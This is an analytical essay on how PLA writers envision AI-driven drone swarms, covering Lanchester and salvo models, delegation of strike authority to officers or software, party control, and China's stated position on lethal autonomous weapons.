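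In 2020 Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up its research and training in drone warfare, according to CNA, and the Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025 stated that future wars would be "uncrewed and intelligent". At the Communist Party congress in October 2022 he called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. Chinese military spending on drones also seems to have risen. CNA cites a 2023 industry report which estimated an increase of 67 per cent after the plan came out, though that report was about a drone manufacturer and may have been optimistic.

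A writer in PLA Daily (2019) argued that a new form of war has arrived once weapons technology has changed, followed by the way armies organize and the way they fight. By this standard, the writer thought, the wars of 2019 were still in the informatized stage, though intelligent features were becoming more visible. The demonstrations since then are evidence only of the change in weapons technology. The PLA reorganized in April 2024, when it set up an Information Support Force, but that force runs the military's networks, so it arguably belongs to the informatized stage too.

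The PLA's goal is more radical than its progress so far. According to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PLA Concepts of UAV Swarms and Manned/Unmanned Teaming*, the PLA wants to turn a force of people supported by unmanned systems into one centred on those systems. Chai Shan, a Chinese military author, calls intelligentized air combat inevitable and expects clusters of uncrewed aircraft to lead it, coordinating themselves under AI management. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the institute had translated Chai's text and thought it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy".

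Earlier writing was much less settled. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a CNA study of 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020, found no agreed definition of intelligentized warfare. More than two-thirds of the articles came from PLA Daily, and they often skipped over technical questions. Some were credulous. One author repeated a story that American forces had used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make Iraqi insurgents surrender. The articles are useful evidence of Chinese officers' hopes and worries, but poor evidence of what their engineers can build.

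### Faster decisions and attacks on command

Most of the theory starts from speed. PLA writers borrow the OODA loop, the American strategist John Boyd's description of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Informatization moved information around this cycle faster. The PLA writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan studied expect AI to speed up every step, and some think it could cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds.

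Few things on a battlefield move fast enough for deciding in a millisecond to matter. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers only 28 metres in a second. Armies spend much more time passing a picture from one service to another, finding a unit that can reach the target, and getting approval.

One PLA proposal deals with the second of these delays. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. They found that PLA Daily was printing one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. In one, two writers from an air-defence brigade suggest that the system should put out a live list of targets. Software would then compare the available weapons and assign each target,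 much as a ride-hailing app assigns drivers, so commanders would no longer decide in advance which unit attacks what.

The passage that Wang and colleagues quote does not make clear who adds a target to the list. If an officer does, the software has only group-level autonomy. If a sensor can add targets by itself, the same software would start attacks that nobody had approved.

PLA writers have firmer ideas about which targets matter most. A PLA Daily article of 18 March 2021 describes precision strikes on the core of an enemy's command system. Unmanned scouts would fill gaps in ordinary reconnaissance, and algorithms would sort their findings together with material from the internet. Officers would then use the results and their own judgement to pick targets. The target in the Atlas test that CCTV broadcast in March 2026 was a command vehicle, which fits the theory, although any army would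 want to hit one.

Other writers prefer corrupting the enemy's information to destroying its headquarters. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found authors who expect armies to falsify data, tamper with software and take over each other's machines. One cites a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria, in which Russian troops used electronic warfare to gain control of six of the 13 drones.

Swarms are clearly vulnerable to such methods, as Chinese writers recognize. An article of 1 April in PLA Daily (2021) predicts that machines will identify targets, plan and strike by themselves, and warns that deception will therefore be aimed at machines as well as people. Its model is the Allied deception before the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to Calais as to Normandy and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs there, and German commanders wrongly concluded that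 the landings would come at Calais. Drones running the same software are likely to all mistake the same inflatable radar for a real one, whereas human commanders can disagree with one another.

### Why some Chinese authors think AI makes war likelier

Some writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample think that AI favours whoever strikes first, and one calls this the "eternal winning mechanism" of war. The side that finds and hits its targets sooner can destroy the other side's weapons before they are used. Swarms increase the advantage of striking first. One missile can destroy a truck carrying 48 drones, but a few minutes after the truck starts launching them, the defender faces 48 targets in the air. Each side therefore has reason to launch early and to fear that the other will.

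Pollpeter and Kerrigan connect this with China's strategy of "active defence", which despite its name has a strong offensive component and may include pre-emption. They infer that the PLA could seek to move first against the United States once a conflict was under way, but none of the articles commits the PLA to doing so.

Some authors think that cheap robots will make war more likely, because wars would take fewer lives and less money, and weaker countries would have a better chance against stronger ones. Others disagree, comparing the destructive power of AI weapons to that of nuclear weapons and pointing to how closely AI and connected devices tie societies together.

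Both sides could be right about different kinds of conflict. No pilot dies when a drone is shot down over disputed water, so the government that lost it has less reason to retaliate. Its opponent may also be more willing to shoot, so small clashes could become more common. Fear of destruction would do more to discourage a large war, but only if leaders expected a small clash to grow into one.

Researchers at the National University of Defence Technology repeated the first argument in 2024. They wrote that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military action by "an individual hegemonic country", presumably the United States. The same reasoning would apply to China, but the researchers do not say so in the passage Wang and colleagues quote.

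Wang and colleagues also found that PLA publications paid little attention to the risk of escalation, but this may reflect their sources rather than a decline in Chinese officers' concern since 2020. The RAND team relied heavily on technical journals, where engineers writing about subjects such as radar recognition have little reason to discuss how wars start. Pollpeter and Kerrigan read mainly newspaper opinion pieces.

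### Goose flocks, bee swarms and ambushes

Swarms came up more often than any other type of unmanned operation in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's articles. Li Jiafu, whose table defines the human "on the loop" unusually strictly, claims that autonomous swarms will be the main way of using drones in future. That claim does not settle who would approve their strikes. This may depend on the form of attack, because the forms that Chinese writers propose require software to make quite different decisions.

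In a "goose flock", drones with different roles attack in sequence. Scouts might find the air defences, jammers and decoys might follow to confuse them, and armed drones might come last. The software has to determine when one stage has succeeded well enough for the next to begin. Suppose the first drones attack a radar and it stops transmitting. They may have destroyed it, or its crew may have switched it off. If the software wrongly classifies the radar as destroyed, the armed drones will fly into a working air defence, but if it requires too much evidence, it will send more drones to attack wreckage. A person could approve every target beforehand and still leave this decision to the software.

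A "bee swarm" sends many drones at predetermined targets at once to overwhelm the defences. Software plans the routes and arrival times and assigns each drone a target. This is the most alarming of the three to watch, but it needs the least judgement about what to attack, because people have already chosen the targets. The difficult case is when drones are left over. If ten drones destroy a radar while twenty more are on their way to it, the software could send those twenty to another target on the list, or to something they have just detected nearby that nobody had chosen in advance.

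The third form is an ambush. Some Chinese authors suggest placing unmanned systems near an enemy in advance, perhaps in the deep sea beside an important strait, and leaving them dormant until needed. If a headquarters activates them with a signal, people still decide when the attack begins. But the signal may not reach them under water, so a designer may prefer vehicles that activate when they detect the sound of a particular type of ship.

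Software that wakes a weapon in this way has to determine whether the countries are at war as well as which ship to attack. An American destroyer sounds much the same in peacetime as in war, and a vehicle that cannot receive messages cannot be called off after a ceasefire. Navies have faced a similar problem since they first laid sea mines, but mines wait for ships, while an armed vehicle could go after one. An ambush by five such vehicles could therefore leave more decisions to software than a bee swarm of five hundred drones.

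These forms can be combined. For instance, a goose flock could end with a bee swarm, and mothership warfare would mainly change where the drones launch from.

### The case for winning by quantity

On 17 March 2026 PLA Daily published an article on how swarms could win by quantity. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) summarized it for the US Army War College. The PLA Daily article argues that the pursuit of peak performance has made weapons more expensive to develop, produce and maintain, and that large numbers of small, cheap drones could do some of the same work. It supports this with Lanchester's square law.

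Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published his ideas about air warfare in 1916. Watkins, in *Lanchester's Theory of Warfare*, starts from two equations for a battle between forces with n₁ and n₂ units:

dn₁/dt = −c₂n₂ and dn₂/dt = −c₁n₁

Each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it and how effective each of them is. The letter c stands for that effectiveness. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that c₁n₁² − c₂n₂² stays the same throughout the battle. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers:

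strength = c × n²

Numbers count twice because a larger force shoots more and also takes longer to destroy.

If 200 cheap drones, each with an effectiveness of 1, fight 50 expensive ones, each with an effectiveness of 16, both sides have a strength of 40,000 (1 × 200² and 16 × 50²) and would wipe each other out. If the expensive drones had an effectiveness of 9, their strength would be 22,500, and the swarm would win with √(40,000 − 22,500), or about 132, of its drones left.

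Comparing costs favours the swarm even more. The two equal forces cost the same if one expensive drone costs as much as four cheap ones. If it costs more than that, the cheap drones are the better buy, even though the expensive drone is 16 times as effective. Advanced military aircraft can cost hundreds of times as much as small drones, which helps explain why swarms appeal to a country with China's factories.

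Some American analysts are moving in a similar direction. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette and colleagues at RAND (2026), recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI that take advantage of mass.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan found PLA writers who disagree and expect AI to let smaller units achieve what only larger ones could before, so that armies will need fewer units. McCauley reports that the 2026 article concedes that morale, command and training are part of combat power, although they are hard to quantify. Drones partly make up for this because they do not tire or panic, but the article still calls for people to set objectives and respond to sudden developments.

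### Where the square law stops working

The square law assumes that each unit keeps shooting until an enemy destroys it, as a fighter aircraft or a tank roughly does. A loitering munition can attack only once, so the swarm shrinks with each attack, even a successful one. The law also assumes that the defenders destroy attackers one at a time.

A salvo model suits one-way drones better. Naval analysts use such models for missile battles between ships, where each side fires a group of missiles and the other tries to stop them. In its simplest form:

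drones that get through = attackers − interceptions

A base that can stop 150 drones will stop all of them in an attack of 150 or fewer. If 200 attack, 50 get through, as does every drone added after that. An attacker facing a defence with a fixed capacity therefore has the advantage only if it can send more drones at the same moment than the defence can stop.

Timing matters because a defence can be limited by how quickly it can stop drones or by how many interceptors it has. If the base can stop 150 drones in any ten minutes and has plenty of ammunition, four separate waves of 50 would achieve nothing. If it has only 150 interceptors in total, the fourth wave would meet no resistance, and the attacker would do as well with waves as with a single attack. A bee swarm therefore suits the first kind of defence, while the second is vulnerable to a goose flock that opens with cheap decoys.

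Microwave weapons violate the model's other assumption, that the defender can stop only a fixed number of drones. They emit a beam of radio energy strong enough to disrupt or burn out electronics, and a single pulse can hit every drone in the beam. China has its own, including the truck-mounted Hurricane 3000. CNA reports that Chinese military researchers closely follow foreign work on directed-energy and microwave weapons, looking for ways to stop swarms.

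A bigger swarm also gives a microwave weapon more targets. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* (2013) explains that Lanchester saw the same effect in the massed ground fighting of his time, where a larger army could deliver more fire but also presented more targets. He thought war in the air was fundamentally different. A microwave beam makes it more like that ground fighting, because the swarm's strength grows roughly in proportion to its numbers rather than to their square.

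The table compares the three cases using invented figures for two defences, a base that can intercept 150 drones and, separately, a microwave pulse that disables 80 per cent of the drones in its beam.

| Drones in the attack | Strength under the square law | Drones that get past the interceptors | Drones left after one microwave pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 20 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 50 | 40 |
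| 400 | 160,000 | 250 | 80 |

Doubling the attack from 200 drones to 400 quadruples its strength under the square law. Five times as many drones get past the interceptors, but only twice as many survive a microwave pulse. A microwave weapon can also fire again for as long as it has power, so a second pulse would reduce the larger attack's 80 survivors to 16.

The pulse column overstates the defender's advantage because it is based on all the drones being in the beam together. An attacker could spread them out and bring them in from several sides. A drone three kilometres away also receives only a ninth of the power that it would at one kilometre. Designers can shield the electronics, though this adds weight and cost. Wide spacing makes it harder for the drones to stay in contact by low-power radio, and arriving simultaneously from several directions requires better coordination. Microwave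 defences therefore give the PLA a reason to want smarter swarms, not just the bigger ones that the square law favours.

None of these models has been a reliable guide to real battles. The Dupuy Institute, which studies the history of combat, says analysts know very little empirically about how combat works, and calls this the "base of sand" problem. The square law explains well why numbers might matter, but it cannot show that 200 real drones would beat 50 better ones.

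### The costs and limits that PLA authors admit

The quantity article acknowledges that its plan depends on controlling costs, producing drones in volume and keeping units supplied. CNA considers it an open question whether China can afford the newest systems at scale. Supply would be a serious problem even for a rich army. A thousand 40-kilogram drones weigh 40 tonnes, and none of them come back, so an army attacking on this scale would have to move another 40 tonnes to the front every day. Wang and colleagues quote PLA logistics researchers who regard the speed of supply as a critical bottleneck for large, rapid strikes.

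Better software and sensors make the cost problem worse. If jam-resistant radios and cameras good enough to recognize targets doubled the price of a drone, the same budget would buy half as many. Under the square law, halving the numbers cuts the swarm's strength to a quarter, so each drone would have to become four times as effective to make up the loss. Under the salvo model, cutting 200 drones to 100 could mean that none get through. The PLA will struggle to build a swarm of drones that are both very cheap and very good at recognizing targets. If it chooses cheap ones, people will have to pick the targets beforehand or accept more mistakes.

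Chinese authors in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample also raise technical objections. They warn that AI systems depend on electricity, networks and command centres, all of which an enemy can attack. They also worry about corrupted data and think current AI responds poorly to situations it was not built for. More recent writers quoted in the RAND study doubt that AI will remove the uncertainty of battle, known as the "fog of war". They expect AI to change the kind of uncertainty, for instance by adding fake signals and videos made to deceive machines.

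The shortage of data may be the hardest of these problems to solve. Software learns to recognize targets from examples, and PLA researchers complain that they have too few real ones, especially for complex air combat and underwater settings. They suggest collecting more data, agreeing on common standards and using simulated data to fill the gaps. Simulation is at best a partial solution, for the same reason that the Northwestern Polytechnical University team's perfect score is unconvincing.

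Communications are another weak point. In the journals Wang and colleagues read, engineers are still working on bandwidth, delay and interference between unmanned systems. Many other papers deal with swarm path planning, formation control and the division of tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that swarm operations are not yet a mature capability.

The study found concrete examples of AI in PLA logistics, such as automated warehouses. For coordination between drones and faster decisions in combat, it found only conceptual discussions and no publicized results. Yet it also cites the National University of Defence Technology's 200-drone test as evidence that researchers are trying out swarm software on real aircraft, which is consistent with that finding if a research trial does not count as use by the PLA.

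The RAND team is particularly sceptical of the theory's idea that AI could make tactical decisions. They argue that AI is already well suited to finding and classifying possible targets, but that tactical decisions require a robust model of how the world works, including what causes what and which risks are acceptable. Current systems lack such a model, except perhaps for the clearest cases. An army that relied on them to approve attacks would give its enemies a weakness to exploit.

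Wang and colleagues recommend watching the PLA's exercises and its deployment of new unmanned systems for signs of progress. Exercises and combat are the best sources of the data that PLA researchers say they lack, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979.

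## How much PLA writers would leave to machines and to junior officers

The RAND team doubts that current AI could safely make tactical decisions, and few Chinese military authors have proposed letting it decide to kill. In their April 2025 work on swarms, Chen and Stewart found that the most authoritative PLA texts do not discuss autonomy. Most of the concepts they found keep a human on the loop. Their sources stress autonomy for non-lethal tasks, and none of the swarm research they found describes drones carrying out kinetic strikes autonomously, though classified research may differ.

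How reassuring this is depends on what each author means by "on the loop". Li Jiafu uses it to mean that a person approves every kinetic strike, while the American sense is looser. The emphasis on non-lethal tasks suggests Li's meaning, though some authors may intend the looser one.

There are also exceptions. The PLA Daily writer who predicted in April 2021 that machines would identify targets, plan and strike by themselves was forecasting future war, not reporting research. But the Northwestern Polytechnical University team, whose simulated swarm keeps hunting after an enemy jams it, published its paper a year after Chen and Stewart's work. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarizes a Foreign Affairs article by Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who read thousands of public PLA procurement requests from the past three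 years. They found that the PLA is also developing aerial swarms that can independently identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on them.

That goes further than the research Chen and Stewart found, though perhaps not as far as strikes without approval, because drones can "coordinate attacks" by dividing up targets that an operator has approved. The exercises that outsiders know about are more modest. Besides the reconnaissance swarms in landing exercises, CNA reports tests of drone formations for "island-blocking scenarios" against targets shaped like Taiwan. It does not describe who or what chose the targets.

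### Orders that a machine cannot read

PLA authors also name a more mundane obstacle: machines cannot read the orders that officers write.

Suppose a brigade orders a company to keep the enemy off a bridge until friendly engineers have crossed. The captain knows without being told that the bridge should stay standing, that the order ends once the last engineer has crossed, and that an ambulance is not a target. Drones need all of this as data, so somebody has to enter the coordinates of the area, the types of vehicle to attack, start and end times, and a minimum distance between any explosion and the bridge. Somebody also has to decide what the drones should do about a vehicle they cannot classify.

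Whoever fills in this form makes decisions that the brigade commander never made. The order gives no end time, so a staff officer has to choose one. Choosing six hours instead of two could mean that the drones are still searching for targets when refugees start to use the road. The PLA could instead have software fill in the form from the order. The software would then set the limits of the attack before any drone took off, and an officer who only glanced at the finished form might miss a bad entry.

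A commander could avoid the translation by writing the order as a form from the start. But the commander would then have to think in terms of areas, target types and time limits, so approving whole categories of target would become the natural way to use a swarm.

### "Humans plan, AI executes"

On 31 December 2024 PLA Daily published an article that assigns planning to humans and execution to AI. This restricts AI less than it seems to, because choosing targets can be part of either planning or execution, depending on how detailed the plan is. A plan may list four radars, or it may only call for destroying the air defences in a valley, which would leave the AI to choose the targets.

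Writers in PLA Daily often give the human commander final authority over operations that use AI. For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Lim counted 45 articles that explicitly gave the commander this authority in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

Articles affirming human authority rose 3.4-fold, but articles on AI also rose over the same period, from 967 to 2,513. The number affirming human authority therefore grew only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per hundred articles on AI. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, which accounts for most of the 3.4-fold rise. The figures show writers repeating a standard position as they write more about the subject, and are weak evidence that the PLA has become more worried about machines taking over.

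The position is also less strict than it sounds. Lim counted phrases such as "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop" without classifying each article by hand. Lim also found PLA Daily writers describing commanders who delegate autonomy within limits while keeping the authority to intervene, which is weaker control than approving each strike. An operator with three seconds to call off an attack would keep that authority without making a real decision.

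The newspaper's writers give a reason for their position. According to a 2025 article, AI cannot settle who holds command authority and responsibility, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Lim calls this a professional rather than a political justification. Lim treats the repetition as evidence of the institution's public commitments and makes no claim about officers' private beliefs.

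### The 2026 articles on junior officers

If humans are to make the decisions, the PLA still has to settle which humans. The South China Morning Post reported that PLA Daily published at least four articles between 30 July and 20 November 2026 arguing that officers at the front should be freer to act on their own judgement. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) describes three of them.

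The 30 July commentary called mission command the "basic mode of distributed operations". Under mission command, a superior sets the objective and the subordinate chooses the method. The commentary said that dispersed units without real-time orders must decide for themselves while carrying out their superior's intent.

On 18 October Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that rigid command arrangements in recent wars had made forces "miss opportunities", because troops had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. In a hypothetical case, a company that spots a missile launcher needs approval from three headquarters, each of which takes four minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would travel eight kilometres in that time.

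Shi and Zhao proposed that a frontline unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again once conditions settle. They also wanted units to already hold enough authority to fight on if their headquarters were destroyed, because large, fixed command posts are easy to find and to hit with long-range weapons. They would keep strategic and campaign-level operations, meaning the direction of the whole war and of its major operations, under centralized command.

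The 2 November article, by Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute, comes closest to setting out a rule for strikes. It describes how Ukrainian units use Delta, a digital battlefield system. According to Xu and Feng, troops can hit a target without asking permission again if it is inside their assigned area and a superior has already delegated the authority. They wrote that time had become "a scarcer tactical resource than firepower".

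According to Radio Liberty's Russian service, Delta has a live map of Ukrainian and Russian positions and a tool that collects video from Ukrainian drones and analyses it with AI. Another tool, Target Hub, divides targets among neighbouring units so that they do not waste strikes on the same one. An auction does the same job for a swarm, but with Target Hub human crews take the targets. The American military analyst Rob Lee told the broadcaster that even junior commanders can use Delta, with some restrictions, while the US Army gives fewer people such access for fear of leaks.

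The broadcaster also recounts a 2025 exercise in Estonia in which one Ukrainian team of about ten people notionally destroyed 17 vehicles and hit 30 other targets in half a day. The NATO battle group they faced had driven around without camouflage and put up tents, so the result reflects the group's poor concealment as much as Delta's performance. Still, Chinese officers would understandably be interested.

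It is harder to tell whether Xu and Feng were recommending the Ukrainian rule. Their article appeared on PLA Daily's page on foreign militaries, where writers can describe another army's practice without asking their own to adopt it. China's effort to learn from the war is the most systematic of any outside power, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026), but it can learn only so much from a war it is not fighting. The PLA could build something like Delta fairly quickly, but its junior officers would have to get used to firing without permission in peacetime exercises, where only a score is at stake.

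Four articles in under four months suggest that interest in delegation extends beyond one author. Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* describes frontline commanders' ability to plan for themselves, within objectives set from above, as critical to the PLA's idea of how to carry out operations. New regulations may also have given headquarters more say over what officers publish. Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, reports that the regulations took effect in March 2026 and cover the content and publication of work on military theory. If they apply to newspaper commentaries, the delegation articles probably had fairly high-level approval. That would mean the PLA has sanctioned discussion of delegation, but not that it has ordered commanders to delegate.

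### What carries over to a group of drones

All three articles are about units of people. The rule that Xu and Feng describe would be the easiest to give to drones, since software can check whether a target's coordinates fall inside an area and whether a permission has expired. In a Ukrainian unit, the rule lets the person who looks at the target decide to fire without asking headquarters. But a swarm following the same rule would fire at targets nobody had looked at, unless an operator checked them.

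Authority that widens under threat is riskier. In a swarm it might work like this:

1. In normal conditions the drones ask an operator before each strike.

2. The software detects a sudden threat, such as incoming fire or the loss of the operator's link.

3. The drones may now attack any air-defence radar in their area without asking.

4. When the software judges that the threat has passed, they go back to asking.

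An enemy who discovered the trigger could jam the link to make the drones less restrained, then set out decoys for them to waste their warheads on, or time the jamming for when somebody else's radar was in the area. A lieutenant in their place might suspect a trick. The fourth step is also a problem, because drones without a link cannot be told that the emergency is over. They would need a substitute, such as a fixed time limit.

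Shi and Zhao did not propose any of this for machines. But if a designer applied their idea to a swarm, losing the link would become a reason to authorize a strike, whereas a more cautious designer would withhold authorization when the link was lost.

Mission command hardly applies to drone swarms. It requires a subordinate to understand why the commander wants something and to change the method when it no longer serves that purpose. A captain guarding a bridge might leave it after finding the enemy crossing at a ford upstream. Drones ordered to guard the bridge would stay there unless someone had planned for a crossing at the ford. Like the Perdix drones, they could work out how to carry out their task but could not choose a different one. A swarm that attacks certain targets in a certain area is therefore following very detailed orders, even if nobody is supervising it.

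### The committee and the commissar

According to DroneXL, a party committee supervises the most important decisions in each PLA unit. A political commissar, an officer who represents the party, is jointly responsible for the unit with its commander. This makes it harder for one disloyal or reckless officer to misuse the unit. In *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future*, a summary of a RAND study, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) write that this dual command slows decisions, and that the PLA's habit of micromanagement could leave frontline units with autonomy in name only.

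Dual command slows some decisions much more than others. A committee cannot meet about every vehicle that a drone finds, but it can meet the evening before and approve an area, a list of target types and a time limit. Swarms that work from prior approval would therefore suit party committees well. The members would settle before launch what the drones may attack, whereas under mission command they might not learn what an officer had decided until after he had acted.

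Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues describe three possible futures for mission command in the PLA. In one, Beijing decides that centralized command no longer works and trusts its officers. Decision-making becomes faster and more resilient, and the usual American tactic of attacking an enemy's command system becomes less effective. Chinese leaders might also become readier to use force. In this future, a battalion commander might choose what a swarm may attack.

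In another, senior leaders support mission command, but mid-level commanders do not trust their subordinates. Some units perform well, while others exceed their authority and make a crisis more dangerous. Senior commanders increasingly use "skip-echelon command", giving orders directly to a unit several levels down. A swarm with a satellite link would make this tempting, since a general could look at the picture and personally approve the strike, and drones would then make command more centralized.

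The remaining possibility is that the party keeps centralized command as it is and accepts slower, worse decisions. The RAND report predicts that the PLA will adopt mission command unevenly and incompletely, which is closest to the second future. Shi and Zhao's limit on delegation fits that forecast.

### Would the party trust software more than lieutenants?

The party dislikes delegation, so it may be as unwilling to trust a swarm with a decision to fire as it is to trust a lieutenant. But the same dislike could lead it to rely on software, whose limits it can set centrally, rather than on the initiative of junior officers.

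The first conclusion rests mainly on Beijing's strong preference for political control through centralized command, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues describe. But they are writing about officers, as are the American analysts in DroneXL's report who doubt that the party will let officers decide. The best argument for extending the point to swarms comes from PLA Daily. If a commander has to decide because only a human can bear responsibility, software is less suited to decide than even the most junior lieutenant, whom the party can put on trial.

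But the party's political distrust of officers is a poor guide to how far it would trust a well-tested machine. The party may distrust an officer partly because it fears disloyalty, and a swarm cannot join a faction or refuse to fire on a crowd. A swarm can make mistakes, and Chinese leaders might well fear an accidental attack on an American ship more than a missed opportunity, but engineers can reduce that risk by testing.

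Lim comes close to the second conclusion, arguing that the purges of PLA leaders reflect distrust of human commanders and that the turn to AI reflects a hope that machines will make up for them. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, the only one left is Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, summarizing Lim's essay, cites an estimate that only about a fifth of the PLA's key posts are permanently filled.

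Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul similarly write that China's political and military leaders do not trust their own chain of command, and that they want AI systems to predict an enemy's moves and compensate for the PLA's lack of combat experience. ISW's *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) reports that since at least 2020 the PLA has discussed using AI to let a single command node coordinate dozens of drones. This interest in swarms is consistent with the leaders' distrust, because one command node needs far fewer junior officers than dozens of separate drone crews.

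Most of this evidence, however, concerns software that gives advice. CSET's *China’s Military AI Wish List*, a study of PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, found that the PLA wants AI decision-support systems and tools for combining data so that it can decide faster. Such software leaves a general in charge, though it may let him do without some of his staff. A swarm that picks its own targets takes a decision away from him, so the PLA could want the software without wanting the swarm. According to UNIAN's summary, Lim notes that the Chinese military press does not support replacing commanders with machines.

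Central limits would also give the party less control than it might expect. A headquarters can restrict a swarm to attacking air-defence radars, but the swarm relies on its cameras and software to identify them. A software error could also affect many swarms at once, whereas a lieutenant who misreads an order causes one incident. For example, if an update made drones mistake a certain kind of ferry for a landing ship, every swarm with that update could attack such ferries on the same day.

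Political control may also corrupt the information on which the software depends. Lim argues that officers who fear punishment may exaggerate their units' readiness, so that AI systems work from false reports. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) similarly argues that planning software trained on censored intelligence could lead China to overestimate its own strength before a conflict over Taiwan. This is a serious problem for software that advises headquarters, but it matters less for a drone's target recognition, because political pressure on officers doesn't change how a tank looks in a photograph.

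Suppose a swarm attacks the wrong vehicle in an exercise, and the unit leaves this out of its report because the commander wants a promotion. The party leadership would then trust the swarm more than it should, and could come to prefer software to its officers partly because those officers had misled it about how well the software worked.

The party probably would not have let its military newspaper print four articles in favour of delegation in 2026, including calls for junior officers to have more authority, if it opposed all delegation or had given up on those officers. The simplest explanation is that the PLA wants speed from both machines and junior officers, within limits set from above. It could then let swarm software handle routes and tasks freely while a fairly senior headquarters kept the authority to approve strikes, target by target or by category.

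### What evidence would separate the two

The two conclusions predict different things that outsiders could look for.

| Evidence | If the party distrusts swarms as it distrusts officers | If it prefers software to junior officers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on link loss | Drones lock their weapons, then wait or return | Drones go on attacking within limits set before launch |
| Control of the target list | An officer approves each target | A high headquarters sets the list, and junior officers cannot change it |
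| Exercises | Human units gain the authority to strike without asking before swarms do | Swarms strike on prior approval while human units still have to ask |
| Procurement requests | Reliable links and screens for approving each strike | Software that recognizes targets and attacks without an operator |
| Response to an accident | The PLA restricts swarms | The PLA corrects the software and leaves its authority alone |

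Exercises would be the best test, because they could show how the PLA treats people and machines in the same situation. If a missile battery needed headquarters' permission to fire while a swarm over the same range attacked without it, it would be very hard to argue that the party distrusts both equally. If the swarm needed permission and the battery did not, that would be strong evidence against the idea that the party prefers software.

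How drones behave when they lose their communications link is less conclusive on its own. The navy might let them continue an attack because they have nowhere to land, regardless of how much the party trusts junior officers. The PLA is also likely to keep its rules for link loss secret, although foreign forces that jammed a Chinese swarm could observe how it responded.

Procurement requests are easier to obtain. A writer in PLA Daily can say that humans plan and AI executes without defining "plan" or "execute", but an officer buying swarm software has to tell the supplier whether the software should wait for approval before it attacks. The thousands of requests that the CSET researchers collected are therefore a promising place to look for how much the PLA would leave to machines, though the PLA may stop publishing new ones.

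## China's stated position on autonomous weapons

China's diplomats, like the officers who buy swarm software, have to define human control precisely. They do so in Geneva, where governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons whose effects are excessively harmful or indiscriminate. Its members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a new rule.

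China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons since 2018. But its definition of them covers only weapons that have five features at once, and no swarm China has shown in public appears to have all five.

### Five features, all required

On 13 April 2018 China's delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), the delegation stressed that the ban was "limited to use only", which would leave countries free to develop and build such weapons.

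China set out the five features in a position paper that year and repeated them in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which calls weapons that have them "unacceptable":

1. Lethality: the weapon has a "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".

2. Autonomy: there is an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".

3. Impossibility of termination: "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".

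4. Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".

5. Evolution: by interacting with its environment, the weapon can learn by itself and expand its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

The 2018 wording, as quoted by Lawfare, an American site on national security law, is nearly the same, but it refers to terminating "the device" where the 2022 paper refers to "the operation". The difference matters for swarms. An operator might be able to call back 40 drones out of 48 when the other eight have already begun their final dives. The operator can no longer stop those eight devices, as the older wording would require, but can still end most of the operation.

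The 2022 paper proposes a legal ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics", so a weapon that lacks any one of them would not be banned. The paper also describes the features of an unacceptable weapon as "not limited to" these five. This wording could allow negotiators to ban other kinds of weapon later, or to add a sixth condition that narrows the ban further.

### A swarm that its operator can recall

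Suppose an officer approves attacks on any air-defence radar in a certain area and launches 48 armed drones. The drones find the radars and divide them among themselves, and the officer can call off the attack by radio.

The swarm is clearly lethal. It does not meet the autonomy condition, because a person chose the area and the type of target, launched the drones and can still intervene. The condition requires human control to be absent during the *entire* process, so one human decision may be enough for a weapon not to meet it. People can also terminate the operation with the recall order.

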